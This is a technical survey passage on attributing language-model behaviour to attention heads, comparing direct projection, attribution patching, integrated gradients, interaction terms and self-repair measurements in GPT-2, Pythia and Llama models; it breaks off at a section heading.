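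A larger experiment with eight new pairs of states and three models gave similar results. Ablating the heads chosen on letters caused drops of 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these model averages, and they selected the heads with only one random seed. GPT-2 is the weakest case because it answered both directions of the question correctly for only 45.8% of the reports, while a rule that ignores the reports and uses only the direction of the question would get 50%.

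## Estimating shares without replacing heads: direct projection and gradients

Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for each head or set of heads. In models as large as Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, researchers often estimate the shares first and patch only the most promising heads. Li and colleagues made their initial selection of heads in Pythia-410M using direct projection, also known as direct logit attribution, which measures what each head adds directly to the answer. Attribution patching, the other common estimate, uses gradients and includes effects that pass through later layers.

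### Projecting a head's output onto the answer

Direct projection works because the final residual stream x at the last position is a sum of component outputs. The final normalisation divides x by a number σ that measures its overall size, and the unembedding takes the dot product of the result with a vector u for each token. With d = u(Mary) − u(John),

logit difference = d · x / σ.

The dot product of d with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so each head's output h_i has its own term in the logit difference:

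s_i = d · h_i / σ.

The logit difference is the sum of the terms for all the heads, the MLPs and the embedding, plus a constant that is the same for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, this constant adds about 1 logit to "John" relative to "Mary", as Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching*. That is a third of a typical IOI logit difference, and it does not come from any head. The constant cancels when the researcher compares two prompts that use the same pair of names. A single ordinary run gives the terms for all heads.

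σ depends on every head's output, since it is computed from the whole stream. Researchers freeze it, using its value from the actual run for every head. The terms then add up, but they ignore how removing one head would rescale what all the others contribute. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the method to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers of 64 heads. They found that patching a single component usually changes σ very little, but warn that this may not hold for zero ablation in the last few layers, which supply most of the stream's final size.

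Explaining a change between two prompts involves two values of σ. Suppose a head has d · h = 2 in both runs while σ rises from 1 to 1.25. If each run keeps its own σ, the head's term falls from 2 to 1.6, so the head is credited with part of the change even though its output stayed the same. Using one σ for both runs makes the head's share zero, but the terms no longer add up exactly to the change. Li and colleagues leave σ out of their formula and use the terms mainly to rank heads.

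### Signed, absolute and norm shares

A set's share is the sum of the changes in its heads' terms divided by the total change. This share depends on what counts as the total. For example, suppose the stream has only two numbers, with d = (2, 0) and σ = 2 in both runs, so a head's term is the first number of its output. Four heads change their outputs, and nothing else contributes.

| Head | Change in output | Change in logit difference | Signed share | Share of absolute values | Share of vector norm |
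|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 0) | +3 | 75% | 37.5% | 15% |
| Q | (3, 4) | +3 | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |
| R | (−2, 0) | −2 | −50% | 25% | 10% |
| T | (0, 10) | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

P and Q together add 6 to the logit difference and R subtracts 2, so it rises by 4. The signed share of P and Q is therefore 6/4, or 150%. This figure is correct, but a reader who saw only P and Q might mistake it for an error.

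Lieberum and colleagues avoided shares above 100% by leaving negative components out of the denominator. They reported that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) explain 80% of the summed positive direct effect on the correct answer letter. In the example, P and Q would each have a 50% share on this measure. The 80% is therefore not a share of the model's logit, and it doesn't depend on how strong the negative components are.

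Signed shares can hide a head whose effects cancel out across prompts. A head that adds 2 logits on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half averages 0. Absolute values taken prompt by prompt would reveal such a head, but they don't show direction, so R's 25% looks like support for the answer. Norm shares measure how much a head writes to the stream, whether or not what it writes is relevant to the answer. T has half of the total norm but no direct effect on the choice between the two names, although later components might still use what it writes.

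Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combine direction and size in an "influence score", which they tested on a DeBERTa model that classifies prompts as benign or as attacks. They multiply a head's projection by two weights, one for the head within its layer and one for the layer within the model. Both weights are based on proximity rather than the plain norm. For a head output z and the layer's total attention output r, proximity is the sum of the absolute values in r minus the same sum for r − z, or zero if the difference is negative. A head's weight is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all heads in the layer.

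If the four heads in the table formed one layer, their weights would be 15%, 35%, 0% and 50%. Q's influence score would then be more than twice P's, although both heads add 3 logits, and R's score would be zero, although R removes 2 logits. The weighted scores also no longer add up to the logit difference, so they can rank heads but can't divide a change among them.

The ablation results give only mixed support for the weighting. Bouger and colleagues disabled six heads at a time on 30,000 prompts, about a third of which were attacks. When they chose heads for their role in detecting attacks, disabling those picked by the combined score made the model miss 257 more attacks, compared with 161 for projection alone and 117 for the proximity weight alone. When they chose heads for their role in recognising benign prompts, disabling those picked by the combined score did less damage than disabling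 those picked by projection alone, lowering the F1 score (which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms) by 0.009 rather than 0.015.

### Effects that projection leaves out

A head can also influence the answer by changing what later heads and MLPs do, which its projection doesn't measure. Lieberum and colleagues patched each of their 45 components and found that the total effect was only loosely related to the direct effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Head 24.18 had a large total effect because it carries information about the correct answer to the last position, where later heads use it to pick the letter. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI task similarly affect the answer through the queries of the name-mover heads, so projection should underestimate their effect too.

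For the same reason, the heads' projected shares may not add up to 100% even when the heads cause the whole change, as they do between two IOI prompts from the same template. The heads' outputs affect the MLPs at the last position, and projection counts the resulting change in MLP output as the MLPs' contribution.

According to Bouger and colleagues, direct projection is also limited because intermediate layers represent information differently from the last layer. They suggest replacing it with a "tuned lens", a separately trained translation from each layer to the output. This might predict a head's importance better, but it would include the effects of typical later processing, so the result would no longer be a direct effect.

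Li and colleagues bound the gap between summed projections and the result of an intervention. Let F be the summed change in the terms of a set of heads. They write the score after an ablation as the original score, minus the heads' terms, plus an error. The error contains everything that projection leaves out, including the response of later layers and the change in σ. They treat patching the same way. If these errors alter the measured effects by at most ε, the change that ablation removes and the change that patching recovers are both within ε of F.

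Suppose the total change is 4 logits, F is 3 and ε is 0.5. The set's share then lies between 62.5% and 87.5%, whichever intervention the researcher uses. With a smaller total change, the same ε would give a wider range.

The bound follows almost directly from how Li and colleagues define the error. The additivity of the stream doesn't make ε small, and they list a small ε as a separate assumption. Measuring ε requires running the intervention, so the bound can't replace the intervention. Using more prompts reduces the sampling error in the projections, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts, but doesn't change ε.

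### When projection suits the question better

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) argue in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that leaving out indirect effects can be an advantage. In their task, models must infer from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" that the question mark stands for addition, but one example follows a different rule, which is often enough to mislead them. Jiao and colleagues propose that heads in early and middle layers take in the conflicting evidence and that late heads, the ones they wanted to find, then fail to resolve it.

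Suppose a researcher patches an early head with its output from a prompt without the wrong example. This removes some of the conflict before it reaches the late heads, so the answer improves and the early head gets a high recovery share, even though that head had no part in resolving the conflict. Projection instead leaves every head with the input it actually received. Jiao and colleagues score each head by how much its direct preference for the correct rule drops when one example is wrong.

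They concede that projection doesn't guarantee causal influence, so they also masked the heads with the highest scores. In Qwen3-0.6B, masking five of these heads improved performance on prompts with a wrong example by 10.3%. In the three larger models the improvement was at most 4.4%, with uncertainties of about 1 to 1.5 points. Masking random heads made performance worse, which supports the choice of heads. However, the evidence that these heads cause the errors is strong only for the smallest model.

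Their finding that the heads lie mostly in late layers is also less informative than it seems, because a method that counts only direct effects tends to favour late heads. Early heads have more layers after them through which to act indirectly.

Patching can also isolate the direct effect. Lieberum and colleagues describe how to replace a head's output in the input to just one later component. If that component is the final normalisation and unembedding, all layers in between keep their original values, and σ adjusts as it should. Jiao and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason to measure direct effects, but it doesn't favour projection over every kind of patching.

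### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates a head's total effect, including the part that runs through later layers. Let M(h) be the score as a function of one head's output h, with the rest of the "before" run recomputed as usual. Patching changes h by δ, the head's "after" output minus its "before" output. The exact effect is M(h + δ) − M(h). If M is close to a straight line over this distance, the effect is approximately

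g · δ,

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to h, taken in the "before" run. Dividing by the total change gives an estimated recovery share. Taking the gradient in the "after" run gives an estimated removal share instead. Direct projection is a special case: if only the direct path counts and σ is frozen, the gradient of the logit difference is d/σ.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers already knew the formula as "input times gradient" before it reappeared in interpretability as attribution patching.

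Its main advantage is speed. It takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for all heads at once. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes, however many heads there are. Exact patching needs one forward pass per head, or one per head and position for a finer analysis. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

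Nanda tested the method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Its estimates were close to the results of exact patching for head outputs, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP, where a patch makes a large change relative to the rest of the stream.

The estimates for heads in one layer add up to the estimate for the whole attention layer, but estimates from different layers do not add up in this way. An early head's gradient already includes its effect through later heads, so adding the later heads' estimates would count that effect twice.

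Even when the estimate for each head is exact, the sum of the estimates can be wrong for a set of heads. In the "both needed" version of the three-head example, v = c + 3ab, so in the "before" state the gradient for A is 3b = 0, and likewise for B. These estimates are exact, since each head's recovery share is 0. But switching on both heads raises the score by 3, while the estimates sum to 0.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

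In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) examined the method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and described two ways it can miss important components. One comes from the softmax that turns query–key products into attention weights. When a head already gives almost all its attention to one token, the softmax is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero.

Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the query-key product is 6 higher for the first token than for the second, which gives the first a weight of 99.8%. Patching the query changes this difference to −2, and the weight falls to 11.9%, a drop of 87.8 percentage points. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0025 per unit, so the gradient predicts a drop of 2 points over the 8 units.

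The other failure occurs when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 2 logits directly and removes 1.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, giving 1.98 instead of 1.8, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

AtP*, the method that Kramár and colleagues propose, has a remedy for each problem. For saturated attention, it calculates the softmax exactly instead of using its slope:

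1. Take a query from one run and combine it with the keys from the other, or do the same for a key.
2. Apply the softmax to get the attention weights that the patch would really produce.
3. Multiply the change in these weights by the gradient of the score with respect to the weights.

In the example, the second step gives the full 87.8 points. Applying it to all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes. But it doesn't correct the estimate for a head's complete output. If that output changes the attention of a later head, the estimate still depends on the slope of the later head's softmax.

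To handle cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the model in the cancellation example has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through just one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum by 11 instead of 12 to make up for the zero, so the average is 0.2. This happens to equal the true effect, but the head no longer drops out of the ranking.

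Because the average uses absolute values, it has no sign and can't serve as a share of a change. AtP* is a way of finding candidates, and Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the top-ranked components exactly to identify any whose effects were overestimated. Components wrongly ranked near the bottom are the greater danger, since nobody would patch them. Averaging over many prompt pairs made the second remedy less useful, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

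### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with an average of slopes along the way from h to h + δ:

effect ≈ δ · (average of the gradients at points between h and h + δ).

With more points, the result approaches the exact effect, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. In the softmax example, the lead falls from 6 to −2. The average slope at four evenly spaced points (5, 3, 1 and −1) is 0.111. Multiplying this by the distance of 8 gives a change of 89 percentage points, close to the true 87.8.

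The researcher can move one head at a time or all heads together, and the two versions measure different things. Moving one head at a time approximates ordinary patching of that head. With ten points, however, it takes ten gradient calculations per head, which is more computation than the single forward pass an exact patch requires.

Moving all heads together takes only ten gradient calculations in total, and the heads' values add up to the whole change. In the three-head example, A and B get 1.5 logits each and C gets 1, so the shares are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% in both versions. These shares add up to 100% rather than 25% or 175%, but they don't show whether both A and B are needed or either one is enough.

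*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that attribution patching's estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects in fully trained small models, and it used integrated gradients instead. Attribution patching is least reliable when gradients are small. They can be small in a well-trained model if the score is the loss, which flattens out as the probability of the right answer approaches 1.

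### How large the errors are

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) split the error of attribution patching into two parts:

exact effect − g · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the head's output changes. Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the first term on the right, either once or in several smaller steps. They compared the results with exact patching on the five components with the largest effects. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

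| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

A single correction can make the estimate worse, as in Pythia-410M, when the patch is too large for the second derivative at the starting point to describe the whole path. In the softmax example, the correction would raise the predicted change from 2 to about 10 points, still far below the actual change of 87.8.

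The errors on factual questions are harder to explain. Integrated gradients and the five-step correction should both approach the exact effect, but in Gemma-2-2B their errors are almost the same, at about 40%. Two different approximations would be unlikely to agree so closely if the only problem were too few steps. Perhaps the estimates and the exact patches measured slightly different things on this task.

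Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging components above a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But this flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had such large errors. One clear success was head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, an early head in the IOI circuit. It ranks 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which understates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its warning value was 1.32, and the correction moved it to 12th.

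According to Zhang and Wang, correcting the estimate for one head takes a forward pass and two backward passes. Patching the head exactly takes one forward pass, so patching seems simpler when the estimate is doubtful.

### A check on Llama-3.1-70B

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared the exact effects of individual heads in Llama-3.1-70B with estimates from attribution patching. The model had to complete abstract patterns, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word is "risk". To find a head's exact effect, they gave the model prompts with a scrambled pattern, replaced that head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

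The Pearson correlation between the two sets of values was 0.983, but the Spearman correlation, which compares only ranks, was 0.60. The top 20 heads on the two lists overlapped by 95%, the top 50 by 90% and the top 150 by 91%.

These figures are compatible because they weight the heads differently. A few heads with large effects can largely determine the Pearson correlation. If 20 heads each raised the probability by 0.05 and the other 5,100 by about 0.001, the 20 would account for about 90% of the sum of squares. The Spearman correlation counts every head equally, and small errors easily change the order of thousands of heads with nearly equal effects. The overlap depends only on which heads rank at the top, where the gaps between effects are probably larger than the errors.

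Despite the lower Spearman correlation of 0.60, the estimates must still contain a fair amount of information about the weaker heads. If the two lists agreed perfectly on the top 150 heads and ordered the other 4,970 at random, the correlation would be only about 0.09.

This result supports using the estimates to choose which heads to patch, but it is weaker support for reading them as shares. A Pearson correlation doesn't change if every estimate is doubled, so 0.983 doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. Small errors can also add up over many heads. If 5,000 estimates were each 0.0001 too high, their sum would be 0.5 too high, which is ten times the effect of a head that raises the probability by 0.05. Pinier and colleagues used attribution patching to rank heads in 16 other models, and they caution that a check on one model doesn't establish the same accuracy for the rest.

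## Why the shares of separate heads do not add up

In the three-head example, the separate removal shares sum to 175% when A and B are both needed and to 25% when either suffices. The recovery shares sum to 25% in the first case and 175% in the second. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute such gaps to an interaction between heads. They use causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the routes it can take, to prove that a head's removal effect equals its recovery effect plus an interaction term. These effects are the numerators of the two shares, so in the example they are in logits.

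### Four runs and one difference

The interaction term for head A combines the scores of four runs:

interaction(A) = v(all) − v(A) − v(all without A) + v(none).

| Run | Sign | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads "after" | + | 4 | 4 |
| Only A "after" | − | 0 | 3 |
| All heads except A "after" | − | 1 | 4 |
| All heads "before" | + | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | | +3 | −3 |

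The proof consists of regrouping the four scores. The removal effect of A is v(all) − v(all without A), its recovery effect is v(A) − v(none), and the interaction is the removal effect minus the recovery effect. For head C the interaction is 4 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 0, so C has the same share on both measures.

The same four runs also divide up the whole change:

whole change = recovery effect of A + recovery effect of everything else + interaction(A).

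When both heads are needed, this becomes 4 = 0 + 1 + 3. When either suffices, it is 4 = 3 + 4 − 3, because A and the other heads can each restore the same 3 logits and the interaction corrects for counting them twice. Removal includes the entire interaction in A's share, while recovery leaves it out. The interaction depends on both A and the rest of the model, so splitting it between them requires an additional rule, such as the Shapley value.

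In the IOI circuit, the interaction is often larger than the effect it modifies. Both are averages, in logits, over the 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names.

| Head | Role | Recovery effect | Interaction | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name-mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | name-mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
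| 10.7 | negative name-mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.6 has a recovery share of 29% but a removal share of −13%, so the intact model does slightly better without it. Head 8.6 ranks first of the 144 heads by removal but 133rd by recovery. In the recovery run, the prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so even a correct signal from 8.6 can't lead the name-mover heads to "Mary". Head 9.9 can write "Mary" into the output by itself, which explains its large recovery effect.

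The sign of the interaction isn't enough to identify a head's role. It is positive for both head 8.6, which helps the model, and head 10.7, which works against the right answer. The recovery effect also varies so much across prompts that its standard deviation is larger than its average for 22 of the 26 circuit heads.

### When the interaction is small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derive what controls the size of the interaction. Let δ_head be the change in a head's output between the two prompts, and δ_rest the change in everything else in the residual stream at that point. The four runs then start from four corners of a parallelogram: the "before" stream, the same stream plus δ_head, plus δ_rest, and plus both. If H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the stream, averaged over the parallelogram, then

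interaction = δ_headᵀ H̄ δ_rest,

|interaction| ≤ length of δ_head × length of δ_rest × largest curvature on the parallelogram.

The error of attribution patching also involved a matrix of this kind, with the head's own change as both factors. Here the matrix describes how the score's sensitivity to the head changes as the rest of the stream changes.

The three-head example shows this if a and b can take any value between 0 and 1. When both heads are needed, the score rises with a at a rate of 3b. This rate goes from 0 to 3 as B switches on, so the mixed second derivative is +3 everywhere. When either head suffices, the rate is 3(1 − b) and the mixed derivative is −3. Since a and b each change by 1, the interactions are also +3 and −3.

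The interaction therefore disappears if the head's output is the same on both prompts, if the rest of the stream is the same, or if the effects of the two changes add. Measuring the interaction takes only four runs, so the bound isn't needed as an estimate, but it explains why similar prompts give more consistent shares. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched outputs of six IOI heads from one prompt's value to the other's, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

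They then ranked all heads by removal and by recovery on several tasks. In GPT-2 small, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the paired prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, 0.603 for a gender-bias task, and 0.513 for completing a range of years with a later year. For IOI with unrelated names, the correlation fell from 0.509 in GPT-2 small to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The lowest value was 0.10, for the year-range task in GPT-2 XL.

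Some of this disagreement probably comes from the many heads whose effects are close to zero. But the rankings of the leading heads also differ. Head 9.9 ranks 1st by recovery but 12th by removal, and four backup heads that rank between 4th and 12th by recovery rank between 15th and 128th by removal.

Tests on artificial models can miss the problem. Tracr translates short programs into transformer weights, so researchers already know how the resulting models work. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001 for any component. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most effects add. An attribution method can therefore do well on these models without having to handle interactions between components.

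### From single heads to sets

When a researcher removes several heads at once, they interact with each other as well as with the rest of the model. The removal effect of a set expands into

sum of the single removal effects + sum of the pair terms + sum of the triple terms + …

The term for a pair is the joint removal effect minus the two single removal effects. For A and B, it is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 when both are needed and 3 − 0 − 0 = +3 when either is enough. These signs are the reverse of those for interaction(A) because each single removal effect already includes the interaction. When both heads are needed, adding the single effects counts the same 3 logits twice, and the pair term subtracts one copy.

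A triple term is what remains of three heads' joint effect after subtracting their single effects and pair terms. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce a change of 4 logits. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so all single effects and pair terms are zero. Removing all three eliminates the change, so the triple term is 4. Testing only single heads and pairs would therefore miss these heads. Testing every group is impractical even for the IOI circuit, whose 26 heads form 325 pairs and about 67 million groups of two or more.

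The sum of these terms is easy to find, however. In the single-head results of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the recovery effects of the 26 circuit heads add up to 3.51 logits and their interactions with the rest of the model add up to 2.15, so their removal effects sum to 5.66. Removing all 26 heads together lowers the logit difference by only 4.75, so the terms for pairs and larger groups must sum to −0.91.

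The shares do not add up partly because some heads work in sequence. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that helps detect the repeated name have negative pair terms. Removing head 8.6 alone reduces the result by 1.214 logits and removing head 5.5 alone reduces it by 1.082, but removing both reduces it by about 1.79 rather than 2.30. Head 8.6 relies on information from 5.5, so once one is removed, removing the other does less additional damage.

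The same expansion applies to the circuit and the other 118 heads as two groups. If their effects were additive, the drop from removing all 144 heads would be 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19 logits, but it is only 3.68. The interaction term is −2.52, so the contribution of the 118 heads changes from 1.44 logits to −1.08 when the circuit is removed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing all heads caused a smaller drop than removing only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the result.

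### How a model makes up for a missing head

A positive pair term means that each head matters more when the other is missing. This is typical of self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablation. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name-mover heads in 2022 by ablating groups of heads, since testing one head at a time doesn't show which heads take over from others.

Later work found that a model can compensate for disabled heads even without backup heads. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues showed in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that head 10.7 of GPT-2 small suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting, if that token occurred earlier in the text. On IOI prompts, disabling the name-mover heads makes the model predict the correct answer, "Mary", less strongly by layer 10. Head 10.7 then suppresses "Mary" less, which partly explains why the score recovers.

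Normalisation can also restore part of the logit difference lost when a head is removed. Suppose the stream's projection onto the answer is 8 and its size σ is 2, which gives a logit difference of 4. Removing a head that supplies 2 of the 8 would lower the logit difference to 6/2 = 3 if σ stayed the same. If σ falls to 1.8 because the stream is now smaller, the logit difference is 6/1.8 ≈ 3.33, so a third of the loss is restored without any other component changing its output.

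Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed self-repair partly to this rescaling and partly to a few late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is ablated. They concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much other heads compensate on IOI when the three name-mover heads are removed. Those heads had been adding 2.52 logits, measured by direct projection, but setting their outputs to zero lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, a gain of 1.11. The combined direct contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.17.

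So the known backup heads provided only about half of the compensation from heads. Much of the other half probably comes from head 10.7. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that its removal effect changes from −1.25 to +0.27 once the name-mover heads are removed, which means it goes from hurting the answer to helping slightly. This total effect includes what 10.7 does through later layers, so it isn't directly comparable with the projections.

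Some heads labelled as backups show little sign of acting as backups. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed the name-mover heads, the effects of removing 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by less than 0.02 logits. Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backup heads using a threshold on their direct effects after a knockout, and they say the choice was arbitrary. A head can pass this threshold without becoming more important after the knockout.

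### Searching for backups after removing the main heads

Gong and colleagues turned this kind of test into a search method, conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies the primary set, here the three name-mover heads, and the method ranks the other 141 heads as possible backups:

1. Disable each candidate alone and measure how far the model's output moves.
2. Disable the primary set and record the new output.
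3. With the primary set still disabled, disable each candidate as well and measure how far the output moves from this new starting point.
4. Score each candidate by the movement in step 3 minus the movement in step 1.

The measure of movement is the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so it can be computed without the right answer. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the measure correctly counts this as no movement.

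The subtraction in step 4 separates heads that become more important from heads that were important all along. It also captures interactions of every size. With three primary heads, a candidate has three pair terms, three triple terms and one quadruple term that link it to the primary set. Gong and colleagues prove that these seven terms add up to the change in the candidate's effect on the logits, before they take the variance.

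Their ablations show how far separate tests can fall short:

| Heads set to zero | Sum of separate losses (logits) | Joint loss (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-mover heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Disabling the backup heads lowers the margin by 0.30 logits when the name-mover heads are active and by 1.02 when the name-mover heads are disabled too. The 11 heads would account for 26% of the 2.57-logit margin if tested separately, but they account for 51% when tested together. Testing the name-mover heads as one set doesn't solve this, because the backup heads that replace them are outside the set.

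Gong and colleagues tested whether the method finds the known backup heads using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 is chance). Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best attribution score taken on the intact model, from a version of AtP*, reached 0.665, and ablating heads one at a time reached 0.603. Measuring effects only after the removal, without the subtraction, gave 0.758.

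The result depends on removing the name-mover heads in particular. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for close matches to the name-mover heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they used the 16 closest matches as the primary set, the AUC fell to about 0.40. Rescaling doesn't explain the result. With the normalisation divisors fixed at their values in the intact model, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983.

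The intact model gives more information about which heads are backups than the gap between 0.941 and 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name-mover heads, without disabling anything, gives an AUC of 0.93. Unlike the attribution scores, this ranking requires knowing which heads are primary. In the ranking with an AUC of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads are known backups, though the other four may not all be errors, given how Wang and colleagues chose the labels.

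Gong and colleagues ran a causal test that doesn't rely on the labels. They disabled the name-mover heads and froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they kept working but couldn't respond to the missing ones. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90. Freezing random sets lowered it by 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The heads the method selected therefore carry part of the repair, and as a set they carry more of it than the labelled backups.

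The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on random token sequences that repeat once. They disabled the four strongest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and then ten more heads chosen by each method. Disabling the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than disabling random heads in all eight models, 6.7 times as much on average. But the average was 6.9 times for heads chosen by AtP* on the intact model. Both averages depend heavily on Qwen2.5-7B, where the factor was above 22. Removing the main heads first therefore clearly helped to find backups in GPT-2 small, but it had no clear advantage for finding further heads whose removal does damage in the other models.

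### Is compensation a reaction?

Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as dormant until an ablation activates them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that a later component always responds to an earlier one with the same strength, and that ablation changes only the signal it responds to.

Ordinary ablation can't distinguish these accounts because it compares only two states, on and off. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the earlier signal in steps. They pair each prompt with a partner that calls for the opposite answer. If m is the midpoint between a component's outputs on the two prompts and Δ is the partner output minus the normal one, they set the component to

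output = m − (λ/2) · Δ.

The number λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the component has its normal output, at 0 the midpoint and at −1 its output on the partner prompt. They then measure how much a later component contributes to the right answer at each dose. A component that switches on in an emergency should contribute a constant amount until the signal has weakened enough, and then more. A component with a fixed response should follow a straight line:

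contribution = own part + γ · λ.

A component with a negative slope γ contributes more as the earlier signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

They tested this on GPT-2 small with 300 pairs of IOI prompts that swap the two names. They set name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 to different doses and measured the ten heads of the known circuit in layers 10 and 11. Seven of the ten followed a straight line with a slope clearly different from zero, and all seven slopes were negative. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and checked them at +½ and −½. Of 40 new averages, only two were more than two standard errors from the prediction, both for head 10.7.

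The slopes agree well with the interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured in a different experiment, in which they replaced the outputs of all three name-mover heads with those from prompts containing unrelated names.

| Head | Rise in removal effect once the name-mover heads are gone (logits) | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | 1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | 0.596 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | 0.260 | −0.084 |
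| 10.6 | 0.097 | −0.012 (not significant) |
| 11.9 | 0.066 | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | 0.017 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| 10.10 | −0.015 | −0.018 |

In both experiments on this task, head 10.7 compensates by far the most, followed by 11.2 and 10.2. Head 10.7 suppresses the answer and is not one of the heads labelled as backups.

Head 11.10, the other negative name-mover head, initially looked like an exception because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. When Ahmad and colleagues set the output of 10.7 along with those of the name-mover heads, the curve became nearly straight. They conclude that 11.10 receives much of the signal through 10.7, which was itself changing.

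The slopes are also related to the model's weights. Across the ten heads, the size of the slope correlated at 0.82 with how strongly the name-mover heads' output weights line up with the later head's query weights. There was no such correlation for the key or value weights. This fits copy suppression, since the queries determine which name head 10.7 attends to, but ten heads are a small sample.

The rest of the evidence comes from Ahmad and colleagues, who tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true/false questions. They varied one or two MLP neurons that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The components were single neurons or parts of heads, selected because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions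 may not apply to whole heads.

Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because replacing an output with its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting it would.

### Where the two accounts meet

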